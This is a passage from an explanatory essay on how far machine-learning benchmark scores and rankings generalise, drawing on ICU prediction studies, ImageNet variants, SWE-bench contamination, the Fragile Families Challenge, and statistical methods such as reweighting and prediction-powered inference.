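The sepsis challenge tested systems on data from one new hospital group. For *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (2025), Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues searched for every study published before December 2023 that used machine learning to predict the deterioration of intensive-care patients from routine records, and found 572. Only 84 (14.7%) tested the system at a hospital that had not supplied its training data, although the share rose from 7% in 2018 to 24% in 2022.

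AUROC fell by an average of 0.037 at the new hospital in the 82 studies that reported it (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052). Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so a system that falls from 0.85 to 0.813 has lost about a tenth of its advantage over chance. Rockenschaub and colleagues call the reduction "milder than anticipated" from earlier work.

Changes in AUROC varied widely around the average. AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5% of them. The largest fall was 0.391 and the largest rise was 0.140. The statistical model used to calculate the average gives less weight to such extremes.

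A large rise in performance at a new hospital is a warning sign, since a system shouldn't do better on new patients than on those it was trained on. Rockenschaub and colleagues take such a rise as evidence that the two groups of patients differed. For example, if the new hospital has more patients who are either plainly well or plainly dying, any system will distinguish them more accurately. These gains pull the average change towards zero, so the typical loss of performance may be larger than 0.037.

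These results also suggest that the size of the drop depends on the metric. In the sepsis challenge, AUROC fell only mildly, in line with the other studies, but utility scores fell below those of a program that never raises an alarm. The average loss across the 82 studies might have looked much worse if they had reported utility, but too few reported any similar measure to compare.

The mild average loss also comes from a narrow set of hospitals. Two public American datasets, MIMIC and eICU, appeared in 83% of the validated studies, and 43% used no other data. MIMIC covers a single hospital in Boston. Much of the evidence therefore comes from moving systems between the same few American sources, and is weak evidence of how they would perform in, for example, a district hospital in Poland. Researchers who test their systems elsewhere may also have built them with that in mind. If so, the 488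 systems not tested elsewhere would probably lose more.

### The case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the Ladder paper, argues in his Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay that a benchmark's accuracy figures apply only to its own images, while its ranking of methods is knowledge that other people can use. Results on the rebuilt ImageNet test fit this claim, but its images came from the same website and had the same categories as the originals. Hardt and colleagues have since tried much larger changes to the data.

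Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, searched LAION, a collection of 400 million web images and their accompanying text, for pictures of ImageNet's categories. They selected images by caption alone to create LAIONet, a dataset of 822,000 images in 915 categories. Systems trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on LAIONet than on ImageNet. Weighting categories by their frequency in LAION lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points.

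CLIP, a model that matches images with text and was not trained specifically on ImageNet's categories, did about equally well on both sets, with a difference of 2%, so harder pictures are not an obvious explanation. This check favours LAIONet somewhat, because CLIP also helped to select its images. Shirali and Hardt found instead that pictures within a category are more varied in LAIONet. They trace this to the people who filtered ImageNet, who saw each picture before deciding whether to keep it and so tended to keep typical ones. LAIONet's pictures were selected by their captions, which reveal much less about how a picture looks. In terms of Meng's identity, ImageNet's filtering created a correlation between being in the data and being easy for a system to recognise.

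Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the ranking of the systems stayed stable on LAIONet. They also cite a 2019 study by Simon Kornblith and colleagues, in which 16 ImageNet models kept almost the same order on other image tasks such as CIFAR-10.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) departed furthest from the original data in *ImageNot*. Their dataset matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each, but they made everything else as different as they could. They replaced ImageNet's categories, including its many dog breeds, with others such as "cleats" and "batter". They used software to choose images by comparing captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. The datasets differ enough that a classifier could identify which one an image came from 97% of the time.

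Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine designs from scratch on ImageNot, covering the main advances in image classification from AlexNet in 2012 to recent designs such as ConvNeXt. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order. The relative gains also matched. When each design's accuracy was divided by AlexNet's, the ratios for the two datasets lay close to a straight line with a slope of 1.01.

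The researchers knew what order they hoped to find, so they could easily have adjusted a design's settings until it ranked where they wanted. To guard against this, they gave every design the same fixed tuning budget and widened the range of settings only if a design failed to train at all.

The result is impressive, but nine milestone designs are easier to rank consistently than close rivals. The best was about 28 points ahead of the worst on ImageNet, so even a noisy measurement would preserve most of the order. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the designs from scratch on the much smaller CIFAR-10, the order held on average, but the error bars of most of the leading designs overlapped.

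There is also evidence against the claim. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt) tested models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as sorting satellite images or pictures from wildlife cameras. On several of these, the better ImageNet models were not consistently better. The favourable result may differ because of the tasks, since CIFAR-10, like ImageNet, consists of web pictures that researchers gathered to compare models.

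### When should a ranking survive?

A ranking stays the same if every system's new score is the same increasing function of its old score. For example, if 90% becomes 60% and 80% becomes 45%, both scores fall sharply but the order doesn't change. Recht and colleagues' model of harder images works this way, because raising the difficulty lowers every system's score according to the same function.

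Real systems also lose something of their own. Write *g* for the function they share and *d<sub>i</sub>* for the extra loss of system *i*, which may come from cues that exist only in the old source:

$$\text{new}_i = g(\text{old}_i) - d_i$$

System 1 then stays ahead of system 2 only if the lead that remains after the shared change is larger than the difference between their extra losses:

$$g(\text{old}_1) - g(\text{old}_2) > d_1 - d_2$$

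In the scanner example, the systems scored 86% and 82%. Suppose that scanner B prints a ward code in the corner of each scan, and that most patients with the disease come from one ward. If the first system gets 7 of its 86 points from reading the code and the second gets 1 of its 82, they will score 79% and 81% at a hospital that prints no codes. If that hospital's scans are also harder and lower both scores by 5 points, the systems will score 74% and 76%. The order reverses because the first system relied more on the code, and the harder scans don't affect the order because they lower both scores equally.

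How much of a whole ranking survives depends on how far apart the systems were to begin with. Suppose that the shared change takes the same number of points off every score, and that the extra losses are unrelated to the old scores. With *σ<sub>s</sub>* as the standard deviation of the old scores and *σ<sub>d</sub>* as that of the extra losses, the correlation between old and new scores is

$$\frac{\sigma_s}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_d^2}}$$

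Suppose the extra losses have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the old scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, as in a field that runs from early attempts to the current best, the correlation between old and new scores is 0.97. Among leading systems whose old scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, it is 0.45. Extra losses that barely affect rankings across a field's history can therefore reorder its top ten. This is probably why studies that span a decade of progress find stable rankings, and why their results are little help to a buyer choosing between this year's leading systems.

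The top five systems in the sepsis challenge are an unfavourable case for rankings, because their utility scores at hospital A lay within 0.032 of one another while their losses between A and C ranged from 0.451 to 0.576. Scores were more spread out across all the systems, but the rank correlation was still about zero. Random differences in the losses would have to be enormous to produce so low a correlation. The losses probably grew with the scores, so that systems that had gained the most from hospitals A and B lost the most at C. A system that rarely raises an alarm scores close to 0 everywhere, so its score has little room to fall.

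So in the sepsis challenge, rankings transferred under AUROC but not under clinical utility, the metric that decided the prizes. ImageNot doesn't contradict this, because Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every design on the new data, while the sepsis organisers ran finished programs at a new hospital without retraining. A ranking of methods may well transfer when a ranking of finished programs doesn't, and the teams' methods might have kept their order at hospital C if the teams had been able to train on its patients.

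### Language models and coding agents

Developers usually release language models already trained, on data that outsiders can't inspect. Hardt argues that this threatens rankings as well as scores, because a worse model may rank higher if its training data included more material like the test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) tries giving every model the same short extra training on material for each benchmark before testing it. Across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, the released models' ranking on one benchmark was a poor guide to their ranking on another, but the rankings agreed much better after the extra training.

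This supports the distinction between methods and products. Comparing models after equal preparation shows what each could do, which is useful to someone who intends to train one further. Most people use a model without training it further, so differences in preparation affect the performance they get.

Coding agents are language models that can search, edit and run software on their own. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated how much the agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified depend on familiarity with the benchmark's 12 popular, public Python projects.

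Experts first tested the models' memory by giving a model the task's identifier and then revealing the bug description piece by piece, without access to the code. Every model gave specific information that was not in the prompt, such as the name of the file to change, on more than 65% of the tasks. On more than 18%, the model recalled part of the actual fix or its tests.

Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects without changing what the software does. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code within files and rewrote the passages near the bug. A class called "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". They ran each project's tests to confirm that reordered or rewritten code still worked and still contained the bug. The share of tasks solved by four models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points in the disguised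 projects, and renaming lowered scores the most. The models also took more steps, over 80% of which they spent navigating the code.

To check whether the disguise had simply made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new bug reports, using only reports from after the models' release. The models needed more steps there too, but their success rate stayed about the same. This suggests that familiarity was the main reason for the losses on SWE-bench Verified. However, Chen and colleagues describe renewable benchmarks like this one as limited in scale, so a small loss on the new tasks could have gone unnoticed.

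The loss reflects both contamination, meaning recall of the fix for a particular task, and knowledge of a famous project's layout. That knowledge is a real skill if the user works on that project, but it creates a distribution gap when the user's code is private. For a company with its own code, the disguised score is probably the better guide of the two, though it still comes from the same 12 projects.

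Rankings depend on how much the models' losses differ, and the difference was as large as 8.4 points. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, analysed the public results for SWE-bench Verified and found that the top 30 entries all lie within 8.8 points of one another. Differences in loss as large as 8.4 points could reorder the whole group. The losses were measured on four models, not on those 30 entries, and four are too few to show whether the order changes on unfamiliar code. Still, the top entries' scores are too close to ensure a stable ranking if their losses vary that much.

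Rankings can change from one set-up to another even on the same 500 tasks. Each entry on the SWE-bench leaderboard combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and controls its steps. In the 2023 to 2025 entries that Liu and colleagues examined, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks across nine scaffolds. Which scaffold did better sometimes depended on the model. Agentless and epam-ai-run changed places between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with a swing of about 75 tasks, or 15 percentage points.

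Teams submitted these entries at different times and put different amounts of work into them, so the scaffold alone may not explain the swing. Three entries that paired epam-ai-run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on different dates solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. So a company that runs a scaffold from the table with a different model can't count on the published order, even if its bugs are just like those in the benchmark.

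## What if nobody can say what the wider population is?

A hospital that doesn't have time to test a system on all its patients can still list them and draw a random sample. Nobody can list all the cases that make up "image classification" or "reasoning", so there is nothing to draw a random sample from, and it is unclear what population the margin of error on such a benchmark describes.

The computational linguist David Schlangen pointed out in 2021 that a task can be defined by a description, such as "name the object in the picture", or by a set of examples, such as pictures with the right names attached. Researchers state their goals as descriptions but test on examples, and no procedure turns a description into all the examples it covers.

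### This box or this machine?

*Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (Puts, Salgado and Daas, 2024) uses an example from the statistician W. Edwards Deming. A factory owner has a machine that makes bolts and packs them in boxes of 100. The owner might ask how many bolts in one box are defective, or how often the machine makes a defective bolt. The box is a finite population with a fixed number of defective bolts, which the owner can find by inspecting every bolt. The machine's defect rate also concerns bolts that don't exist yet, so the second question only makes sense if production is a random process. Statisticians call such a process an infinite population.

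If the owner inspects a whole box of 100 bolts and finds four defective, the box's defect rate is exactly 4%. As an estimate of the machine's defect rate, though, 4% still has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

A claim about the million scans in a hospital's archive refers to a finite set of images, but a claim about image classification in general seems to need some stable process that produces images and their labels. Researchers disagree about whether such a process exists.

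### A museum of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no dataset can represent a general ability such as understanding language. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. The museum has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and its last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside.

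Their main examples are ImageNet and GLUE, a set of English-language tests that was an important target for language models from 2018. GLUE's makers informally asked colleagues for suggestions, got 30 proposals, and filtered them largely by licensing, file format and whether existing systems still had room to improve. The tasks they kept all involved judging a sentence or a pair of sentences. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the pictures came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Another group found that searching for pictures in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different images of weddings and even spices.

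People nevertheless drew very broad conclusions from such scores. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that one of its models had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues think that a larger benchmark would not justify such claims, just as more rooms would not let the museum hold everything in the world.

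The museum comparison goes too far in one respect. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters is also finite, but it can represent a country quite well. GLUE's tasks were not drawn at random, and nobody could say what population they should have been drawn from. A benchmark can still be informative when its tasks are chosen arbitrarily. When Salaudeen and Hardt replaced ImageNet's categories with different ones, the image classifier designs they compared ranked in the same order.

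Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. They would study broader abilities in other ways, for example by building test items that systematically cover each aspect of a problem, or by removing parts of a system to see what each part contributes.

### Only populations that exist

Machine learning textbooks usually assume that data points are random draws from a "true" probability distribution, which plays the role of Deming's machine. In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue that no such distribution exists for data about people.

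In one of their examples, only three borrowers among millions share a very favourable profile, and two of them happen to default. It would be odd to call two-thirds the true risk for this profile, since one more borrower would change the figure to a half or three-quarters. The figure also depends on whether the records cover ten years or twenty.

To show the effect of such choices on real data, they trained models to predict incomes in the four largest US states, some on 2017 data and others on data from 2014 to 2017. Both kinds were about equally accurate on 2018 data, but their predictions differed by at least 10% for roughly one person in ten. If there were one true distribution to approximate, it would be hard to say which of the two was closer to it.

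Höltgen and Williamson propose to talk about finite populations and the ways of drawing a sample from them. If a system gets 860 of the 1,000 scans in an archive right, it gets between 79 and 93 right in about 98% of the possible samples of 100 scans. This follows from counting the samples and doesn't require the scans themselves to be random.

They show that the same approach works for learning, where a team picks its system by how well it does on the cases it has drawn. Let a team draw *l* cases from a population and leave at least as many behind. Let *h* be the flexibility of the family of systems it chooses from, defined as the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. Then the share of draws in which any system's error rate on the remaining cases differs from its error rate on the drawn ones by more than *ε* is less than

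$$9\,\frac{(2l)^h}{h!}\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 l/4}$$

With *h* = 10 and a tolerance of 10 points, the formula guarantees nothing for 30,000 cases, because the bound is far above 1. For 50,000 cases, the bound is about one draw in eight billion. The classical theorem about "true" distributions has the same formula, so dropping the machine loses nothing mathematically.

The theorem covers only cases that were in the population when the team drew its sample. It covers next year's borrowers only if somebody argues that they belong to the same population as this year's. Höltgen and Williamson see this as an advantage, because it forces researchers to say how the people in their data relate to the people on whom they will use the system. For image classification, though, a finite population would have to be something like all the photos uploaded to Flickr in 2013 that show one of 1,000 objects, which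 is precise but much narrower than what people want to know about.

Höltgen and Williamson also limit their argument. They accept true distributions as a useful idealisation for gambling devices, and they allow that many languages may be stable enough to treat the same way. Puts and colleagues, who work for the Dutch and Spanish statistics offices, combine the two views. They want statistics about the box, but they assume a true random mechanism when they analyse the errors of a model that helps produce those statistics.

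### Words as a sample of a language

Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about whether to treat test items as a sample from a larger set that nobody has listed. The best-known paper on the question is Herbert Clark's from 1973, which described what he called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a post on a statistics blog, traces the idea to a 1964 paper by Coleman.

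Suppose researchers want to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs. They choose 20 nouns and 20 verbs and time 50 people on all 40 words. The usual analysis tests whether the result would hold for 50 new people. It treats the people as a "random effect", meaning a sample from a larger group, and the words as a "fixed effect", as if no other words existed. The researchers then report a result about nouns and verbs in general, although the analysis did not test whether it would hold for new words.

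Suppose reading times for words of the same kind have a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, and the noun–verb difference varies between people with a standard deviation of 30. Even if nouns and verbs are equally fast in the language, the researchers' choice of 20 nouns and 20 verbs will typically throw the measured difference off by 40 × √(2/20), or 12.6 milliseconds. The choice of 50 people adds only 30/√50, or 4.2. The usual analysis includes only the 4.2, so any difference above about 8.5 milliseconds counts as significant. Differences that large will occur about half the time, although the researchers think their risk of a false alarm is 5%. Testing 200 people instead of 50 lowers the threshold and raises the false alarm rate to about three-quarters.

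These invented figures are severe but possible. In 1976 Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that the rate of false alarms could be at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases. They also found that the corrected tests were very conservative, and so will miss real effects, when words differed little or when people all responded similarly to the treatment.

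In *How to deal with `the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999) reply that a good design can control for differences between words. In a study of typefaces, for example, every word can appear in both typefaces, so the effect of a slow word cancels out. Similarly, running two systems on the same questions cancels out the effect of a hard question. But one system may be better suited to certain questions, and that effect doesn't cancel out, so its lead would change with a different set of questions.

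In 2020 the psychologist Tal Yarkoni revived and widened Clark's argument. *The generalizability crisis* argues that researchers who treat their participants as a sample from a wider population should do the same with everything else they want to generalise over, including stimuli, tasks and research sites. Calculating error bars for new problems already treats a benchmark's questions as a sample, and Yarkoni's argument would also treat the benchmark itself as one. Somebody who measures "reasoning" with one benchmark has a sample of one, so they can't estimate how much results vary between benchmarks.

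Anyone who draws a conclusion about verbs from 20 verbs is already using them as a sample. But the researchers did not draw their verbs at random from English. They probably picked short, common ones. The larger set is therefore something like "the verbs these researchers might have picked", and nobody knows whether that set would stay the same if they started again. ImageNet is one of the few cases where this has been checked. When Recht and colleagues repeated the process used to build its test set, scores fell by far more than the margin of error, which is about 0.4 points for 50,000 images by the standard formula. Noise in matching the new images to the originals explained most but not all of the drop.

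Daniël Lakens rejected Yarkoni's starting point, arguing that researchers test predictions deduced from a theory, so an experiment need not be a sample of anything. Yarkoni replied in *Induction is not optional (if you’re using inferential statistics)* that anyone who runs a statistical test is already reasoning from a sample to something larger. *Observing effects in various contexts won’t give us general psychological theories* (2021) argues that even many varied samples don't produce general knowledge, which comes instead from a theory of what the cases have in common. It adds that past behaviour is an especially poor guide in psychology because people change what they do as they learn.

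The scanner example shows how a theory can help. If researchers know that a system reads the ward code in the corner of each scan, they can predict, without sampling any hospitals, that it will fail at every hospital that prints no codes. But they would probably only discover that the system relies on the code after it had failed somewhere, so the theory depends on varied tests too.

### A chain of inferences

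Freiesleben and Zezulka try to do without a list. They borrow from educational testing, where psychologists have long had to justify conclusions about abilities that nobody can observe directly. They follow an approach, due largely to Michael Kane, in which validity is a property of the conclusions drawn from a score, so the same score can justify one conclusion but not another.

The researcher states the intended conclusion and the conditions it depends on, collects evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. A broad conclusion takes several steps, which Kane compares to the spans of a bridge. If one step fails, the conclusion fails even if the others are sound.

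| Step | From | To | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | the score on the test cases | performance on more cases from the same population | the cases are independent of the system, are independent draws from one population, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | performance on this benchmark | performance on other relevant benchmarks | results are similar on related problems and data, and informative about other metrics |
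| Conceptualisation | performance across benchmarks | performance on the task as described in words | the learning problem describes the task, the data represent its classes, and the metric reflects success |
| Predictability | the lowest error any system reached | the lowest error possible | the systems are diverse, the data are plentiful, and the relevant facts are recorded |
| Decision | performance on the task | a rule for acting on it | the rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to subgroups, and has no harmful side effects |

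Only generalisation requires something like a random draw. Extrapolation rests mostly on experiments with other data, and conceptualisation mostly on reasoning about what the task involves.

In ImageNet's case, that reasoning reveals a problem with the metric. Each picture has one official label, but about 20% of the pictures have several plausible ones, so the ImageNet competition accepted an answer if the official label was among a system's five guesses. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", a system that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" is marked correct, while one that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign is marked wrong, even if the picture shows a dog in a street. When experts supplied several labels per picture, the differences between systems shrank. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet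 is much better evidence for how systems rank on image classification than for their error rates.

The extrapolation step has the same problem, because it needs results on other "relevant" benchmarks. For a claim about image classification in general, Freiesleben and Zezulka count essentially every other version of the task as relevant, and nobody can list those either. Their method doesn't solve this, but it makes the claim easier to challenge. For example, models that did better on ImageNet were not consistently better on wildlife camera images. That is direct evidence against one of the conditions, so anyone defending the claim has to narrow it or explain the exception.

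### Are teenagers' lives unpredictable?

Freiesleben and Zezulka also apply the method to a benchmark from sociology. The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 used data from a study that had followed more than 4,200 American families for 15 years and interviewed them six times. Competitors had to predict up to six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, "grit" (perseverance), and whether the household had suffered material hardship in the past year. They submitted 160 models, ranging from conventional statistics to machine learning.

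The score compared a model's squared errors with those of somebody who always guesses the average from the training data:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is a child's actual outcome, *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* the prediction and *ȳ* the average. A perfect model scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for a parent losing a job. Because the errors are squared, a score of 0.19 means the typical error was only 10% smaller than if the model had always guessed the average. If grades usually lie 0.7 from the average, the best model was typically off by 0.63.

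It is tempting to conclude that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. That conclusion needs four of the steps in the table.

The generalisation step is well supported. The organisers scored the models on data from the latest round of interviews, which no competitor had seen. Resampling the test data changed the top model for grades more than half the time. This would weaken a claim about which method was best, but not the conclusion that all the models did badly.

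Extrapolation is less secure. Researchers who tried to predict reoffending, death or long-term unemployment also had limited success. But a 2025 study of people in their forties predicted hourly wages with a score of 0.53 on the same metric, although total income and employment remained hard to predict. Another study predicted with high accuracy which students would drop out of school.

Defining the wider population depends on what counts as a life outcome. Grades, grit and hardship are established measures, but they have little in common, and one may be much more predictable than another. The families studied were also poorer and more marginalised than the US population, because the study was designed to learn about unmarried parents in large cities. The outcomes were measured when the children were fifteen, an unsettled age, and the outcomes of older adults are probably easier to predict.

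The predictability step is the weakest. Write *m*(*x*) for the average outcome among children whose families gave the same answers *x* in the interviews. No model that sees only those answers can beat this average, and the expected squared error of any model *f* splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - f(x))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - m(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(m(x) - f(x))^2\big]$$

The last term measures how far the model is from the best one. With 160 models of many kinds, it is unlikely that everybody overlooked a much better method. But the data contained 12,942 features for only 4,242 families, which is very little to learn from, so even the best model may be far from *m*.

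The other term depends on what the interviewers recorded. In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues published interviews with 40 of the families, concentrating on children whose grades the models had got wrong. One girl had done better than predicted because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey had not asked about. Some survey answers were too coarse or wrong. In other cases, something had happened after the last interview whose data the models used. Better questions could remove the first two kinds of error, so only the third suggests a limit on prediction itself.

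Höltgen and Williamson's argument raises a further difficulty, because *m* is defined over an imagined, infinite population of families. With 12,942 features, almost certainly no two real families gave identical answers, so within the actual study *m*(*x*) is each child's own outcome. A look-up table would then predict every child's outcome perfectly, making every life fully predictable by this definition. A finite-population version of the claim, that no method anybody tried could learn from some of these families to predict the rest well, avoids this problem. The challenge directly supports that version, which concerns methods and records and does not establish whether lives are inherently unpredictable.

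Freiesleben and Zezulka narrow their conclusion in much the same way. They accept that many life outcomes can be predicted better than chance, but think predictions from the data usually available are very likely to be poor, especially for young and marginalised people. They would treat this as a warning to governments that want to allocate help by algorithm. Going further would require the decision step. Officials who trust predictions too much may misdirect money, while those who dismiss them may run less effective programmes.

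### When the task is an ability

The sociologists knew what they were measuring, because schools record children's grades, but there is no such record of a language model's "reasoning". Freiesleben and Zezulka say that a claim about an ability of this kind also needs a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to other abilities, and test data that represent the behaviour the theory connects with it.

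Psychologists have spent decades developing theories of human intelligence, and their tests can still miss part of an ability or reward something irrelevant to it. For example, questions from the AIME school competition miss part of mathematical reasoning when used to test language models, because their convenient numbers hide arithmetic mistakes. Freiesleben and Zezulka doubt that researchers can simply reuse human tests, because it is unclear whether language models solve problems in a way comparable to people. A person who does well on contest problems can usually also follow a simple argument about a bus timetable, but researchers need separate evidence that the same is true of a language model.

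## How can researchers check whether a result generalises?

Researchers can check whether a result generalises once the claim covers cases they can describe and collect, such as next year's scans at a group of hospitals. The easiest checks use existing results, while the hardest need labelled data from places that played no part in building the system. It makes sense to start with the easy checks, because they often show which of the harder ones is worth doing.

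### Comparing the test data with the target population

Researchers first write down which cases the claim covers. "Detecting disease on scans" is too vague to check, but "every scan that this hospital's two machines will make of adults next year" is precise enough for anyone to decide whether a given scan counts. Mendrik and Aylward ask challenge organisers to describe the whole research problem, then set out in a purpose statement which part of it the challenge covers.

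The researchers then list the variables likely to affect performance and compare their distribution in the test data with that in the target population. For the scanner example, the comparison might look like this:

| Group of scans | Share of test data | Share of target population | System's accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| Scanner B | 20% | 60% | 70% |
| Patients over 75 | 25% | 25% | 84% |
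| Blurred by movement | 10% | not known | 50% |

A mismatch matters only if performance depends on the variable. The system does about as well on older patients as on everybody else, so the score would hardly change if the target population had more of them. The mix of scanners is a problem because the shares differ and so does the accuracy. Blur could be a problem too, and somebody needs to look through a few hundred of the target hospital's scans to find out how common it is. (The 50% comes from only ten scans, and its 95% interval runs from 24% to 76%.)

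Experts can guess wrongly about which variables matter. NIST estimated how hard each question in GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, was for 22 language models. Chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions, but the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the models' results. An evaluator who matched a test to the target population on those labels would have gained almost nothing. Sorting a system's mistakes by every recorded variable is safer. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in second-language teaching, did this for 12 competencies and found that all nine models it tested performed unevenly across them. A school that mostly needs two of the 12 should therefore rely on those two scores rather than the total.

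Comparing one variable at a time can miss differences in how variables combine. The test data could have the right share of older patients and the right share of scans from scanner B, yet include no older patient scanned on B. Researchers also can't compare variables that nobody recorded.

A cruder check covers many variables at once. Researchers train a program to tell the test scans from unlabelled scans from the target hospital, as Salaudeen and Hardt did with ImageNot and ImageNet. If the program does no better than guessing on scans it hasn't seen, the two sets probably look alike, though the sample may be too small or the program too weak to find a difference. If it succeeds, the difference it found may be harmless, such as a different margin around the image. The check also doesn't show whether radiologists at the two hospitals label scans in the same way.

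### Reweighting the score

If the shares differ and every group appears in the test data, researchers can recalculate the score for the target population's mix. They multiply the accuracy in each group by that group's share of the target population and add up the results. With 40% of scans from scanner A and 60% from scanner B, the estimate is

$$0.4 \times 90\% + 0.6 \times 70\% = 78\%$$

The system's 86% on the test was therefore eight points too high for this hospital, if the accuracy on each machine carries over.

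*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighted average to estimate how people would rate all of a system's answers when they have time to rate only some. People rate a random sample from each group, which guarantees that the estimate is right on average. A researcher who reweights an existing benchmark has to assume that its cases resemble a random sample from each group.

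Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. If *W<sub>h</sub>* is the target share of group *h*, *p<sub>h</sub>* the accuracy in it and *n<sub>h</sub>* the number of test cases from it, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}$$

The standard error is 3.4 points with the original 80:20 mix and 6.3 points with the new mix, so the 95% interval around the 78% is about 66% to 90%. The error grows because 60% of the estimate now depends on only 20 scans. The 100 scans therefore give about the same precision as 43 drawn at random from the target hospital.

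Researchers can also use the formula to choose which scans to label next. Labelling another 50 scans from scanner B would lower the standard error from 6.3 points to 3.5, while another 50 from scanner A would lower it only to 6.2.

A new mix of scans can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the second system, which scored 82%, was right on 66 of the 80 scans from A and 16 of the 20 from B. Its estimated accuracy at the target hospital would be 81%, three points ahead of the challenge winner. The margin of error on that lead is about 12 points, so this evidence gives the hospital no good reason to choose the second system or to trust the original ranking.

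The method's weak point is its assumption that scans from scanner B are as hard at the target hospital as in the test. Suppose 15 of the 20 test scans from B were sharp, and the system got 12 of those right (80%), but only 2 of the 5 blurred ones (40%). If half the target hospital's scans from B are blurred, accuracy on that machine will be about 60%, and overall accuracy will be 72% instead of 78%. Reweighting by scanner alone can't detect this difference.

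Researchers could reweight by scanner and blur together, but the estimate for blurred scans from B would then be based on five cases. Adding more variables quickly makes the groups even smaller. Five variables with four categories each make 1,024 combinations, so a test set of 100 scans will leave most of them empty. An empty group, like the untested scanner C, has no score to reweight.

### A small random sample and an automatic grader

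Labelling a random sample from the target population avoids these assumptions about old cases, but expert labels are expensive. Researchers can get a more precise estimate from a small labelled sample by combining it with an automatic grader, a program that judges many more cases and is cheaper but less reliable than experts. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for this that does not assume the grader is accurate.

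Suppose a language model scored 86% on a public benchmark of customer questions, and a company wants to know how well it would answer its own customers. The company draws 10,000 questions from its records, runs the model on them, and has a second language model grade the answers. The grader accepts 82%. Staff then mark the answers to another 300 questions, drawn at random from the same records, and the grader marks those too. The staff accept 76% of the 300 and the grader accepts 81%, so the grader is about 5 points too generous. The estimate is

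$$82\% - (81\% - 76\%) = 77\%$$

In general, let *ŷ* be the grader's mark (1 or 0) and *y* the staff's mark, with *N* cases that only the grader has marked and *n* cases that both have marked:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{y}_j \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)$$

Each of the two averages adds its own sampling error, and the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(\hat{y}-y)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(\hat{y})}{N}}$$

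Suppose the grader and the staff disagree on 27 of the 300 answers, or 9%. Since the gap is 5 points, the grader must have accepted 21 answers that the staff rejected and rejected 6 that they accepted. The variance of the difference is 0.09 − 0.05², or 0.0875, and the standard error of the combined estimate is 1.8 points. The 300 staff marks alone have a standard error of 2.5 points, and the staff would have had to mark about 600 answers to match the combined estimate. Its 95% interval runs from about 74% to 80%, well below the benchmark's 86%.

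The gain comes from the grader agreeing with the staff on most individual answers, which leaves little variation to estimate. Enlarging the automatically graded sample soon stops helping. Grading a million answers instead of 10,000 would lower the standard error by less than a twentieth of a point, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 300.

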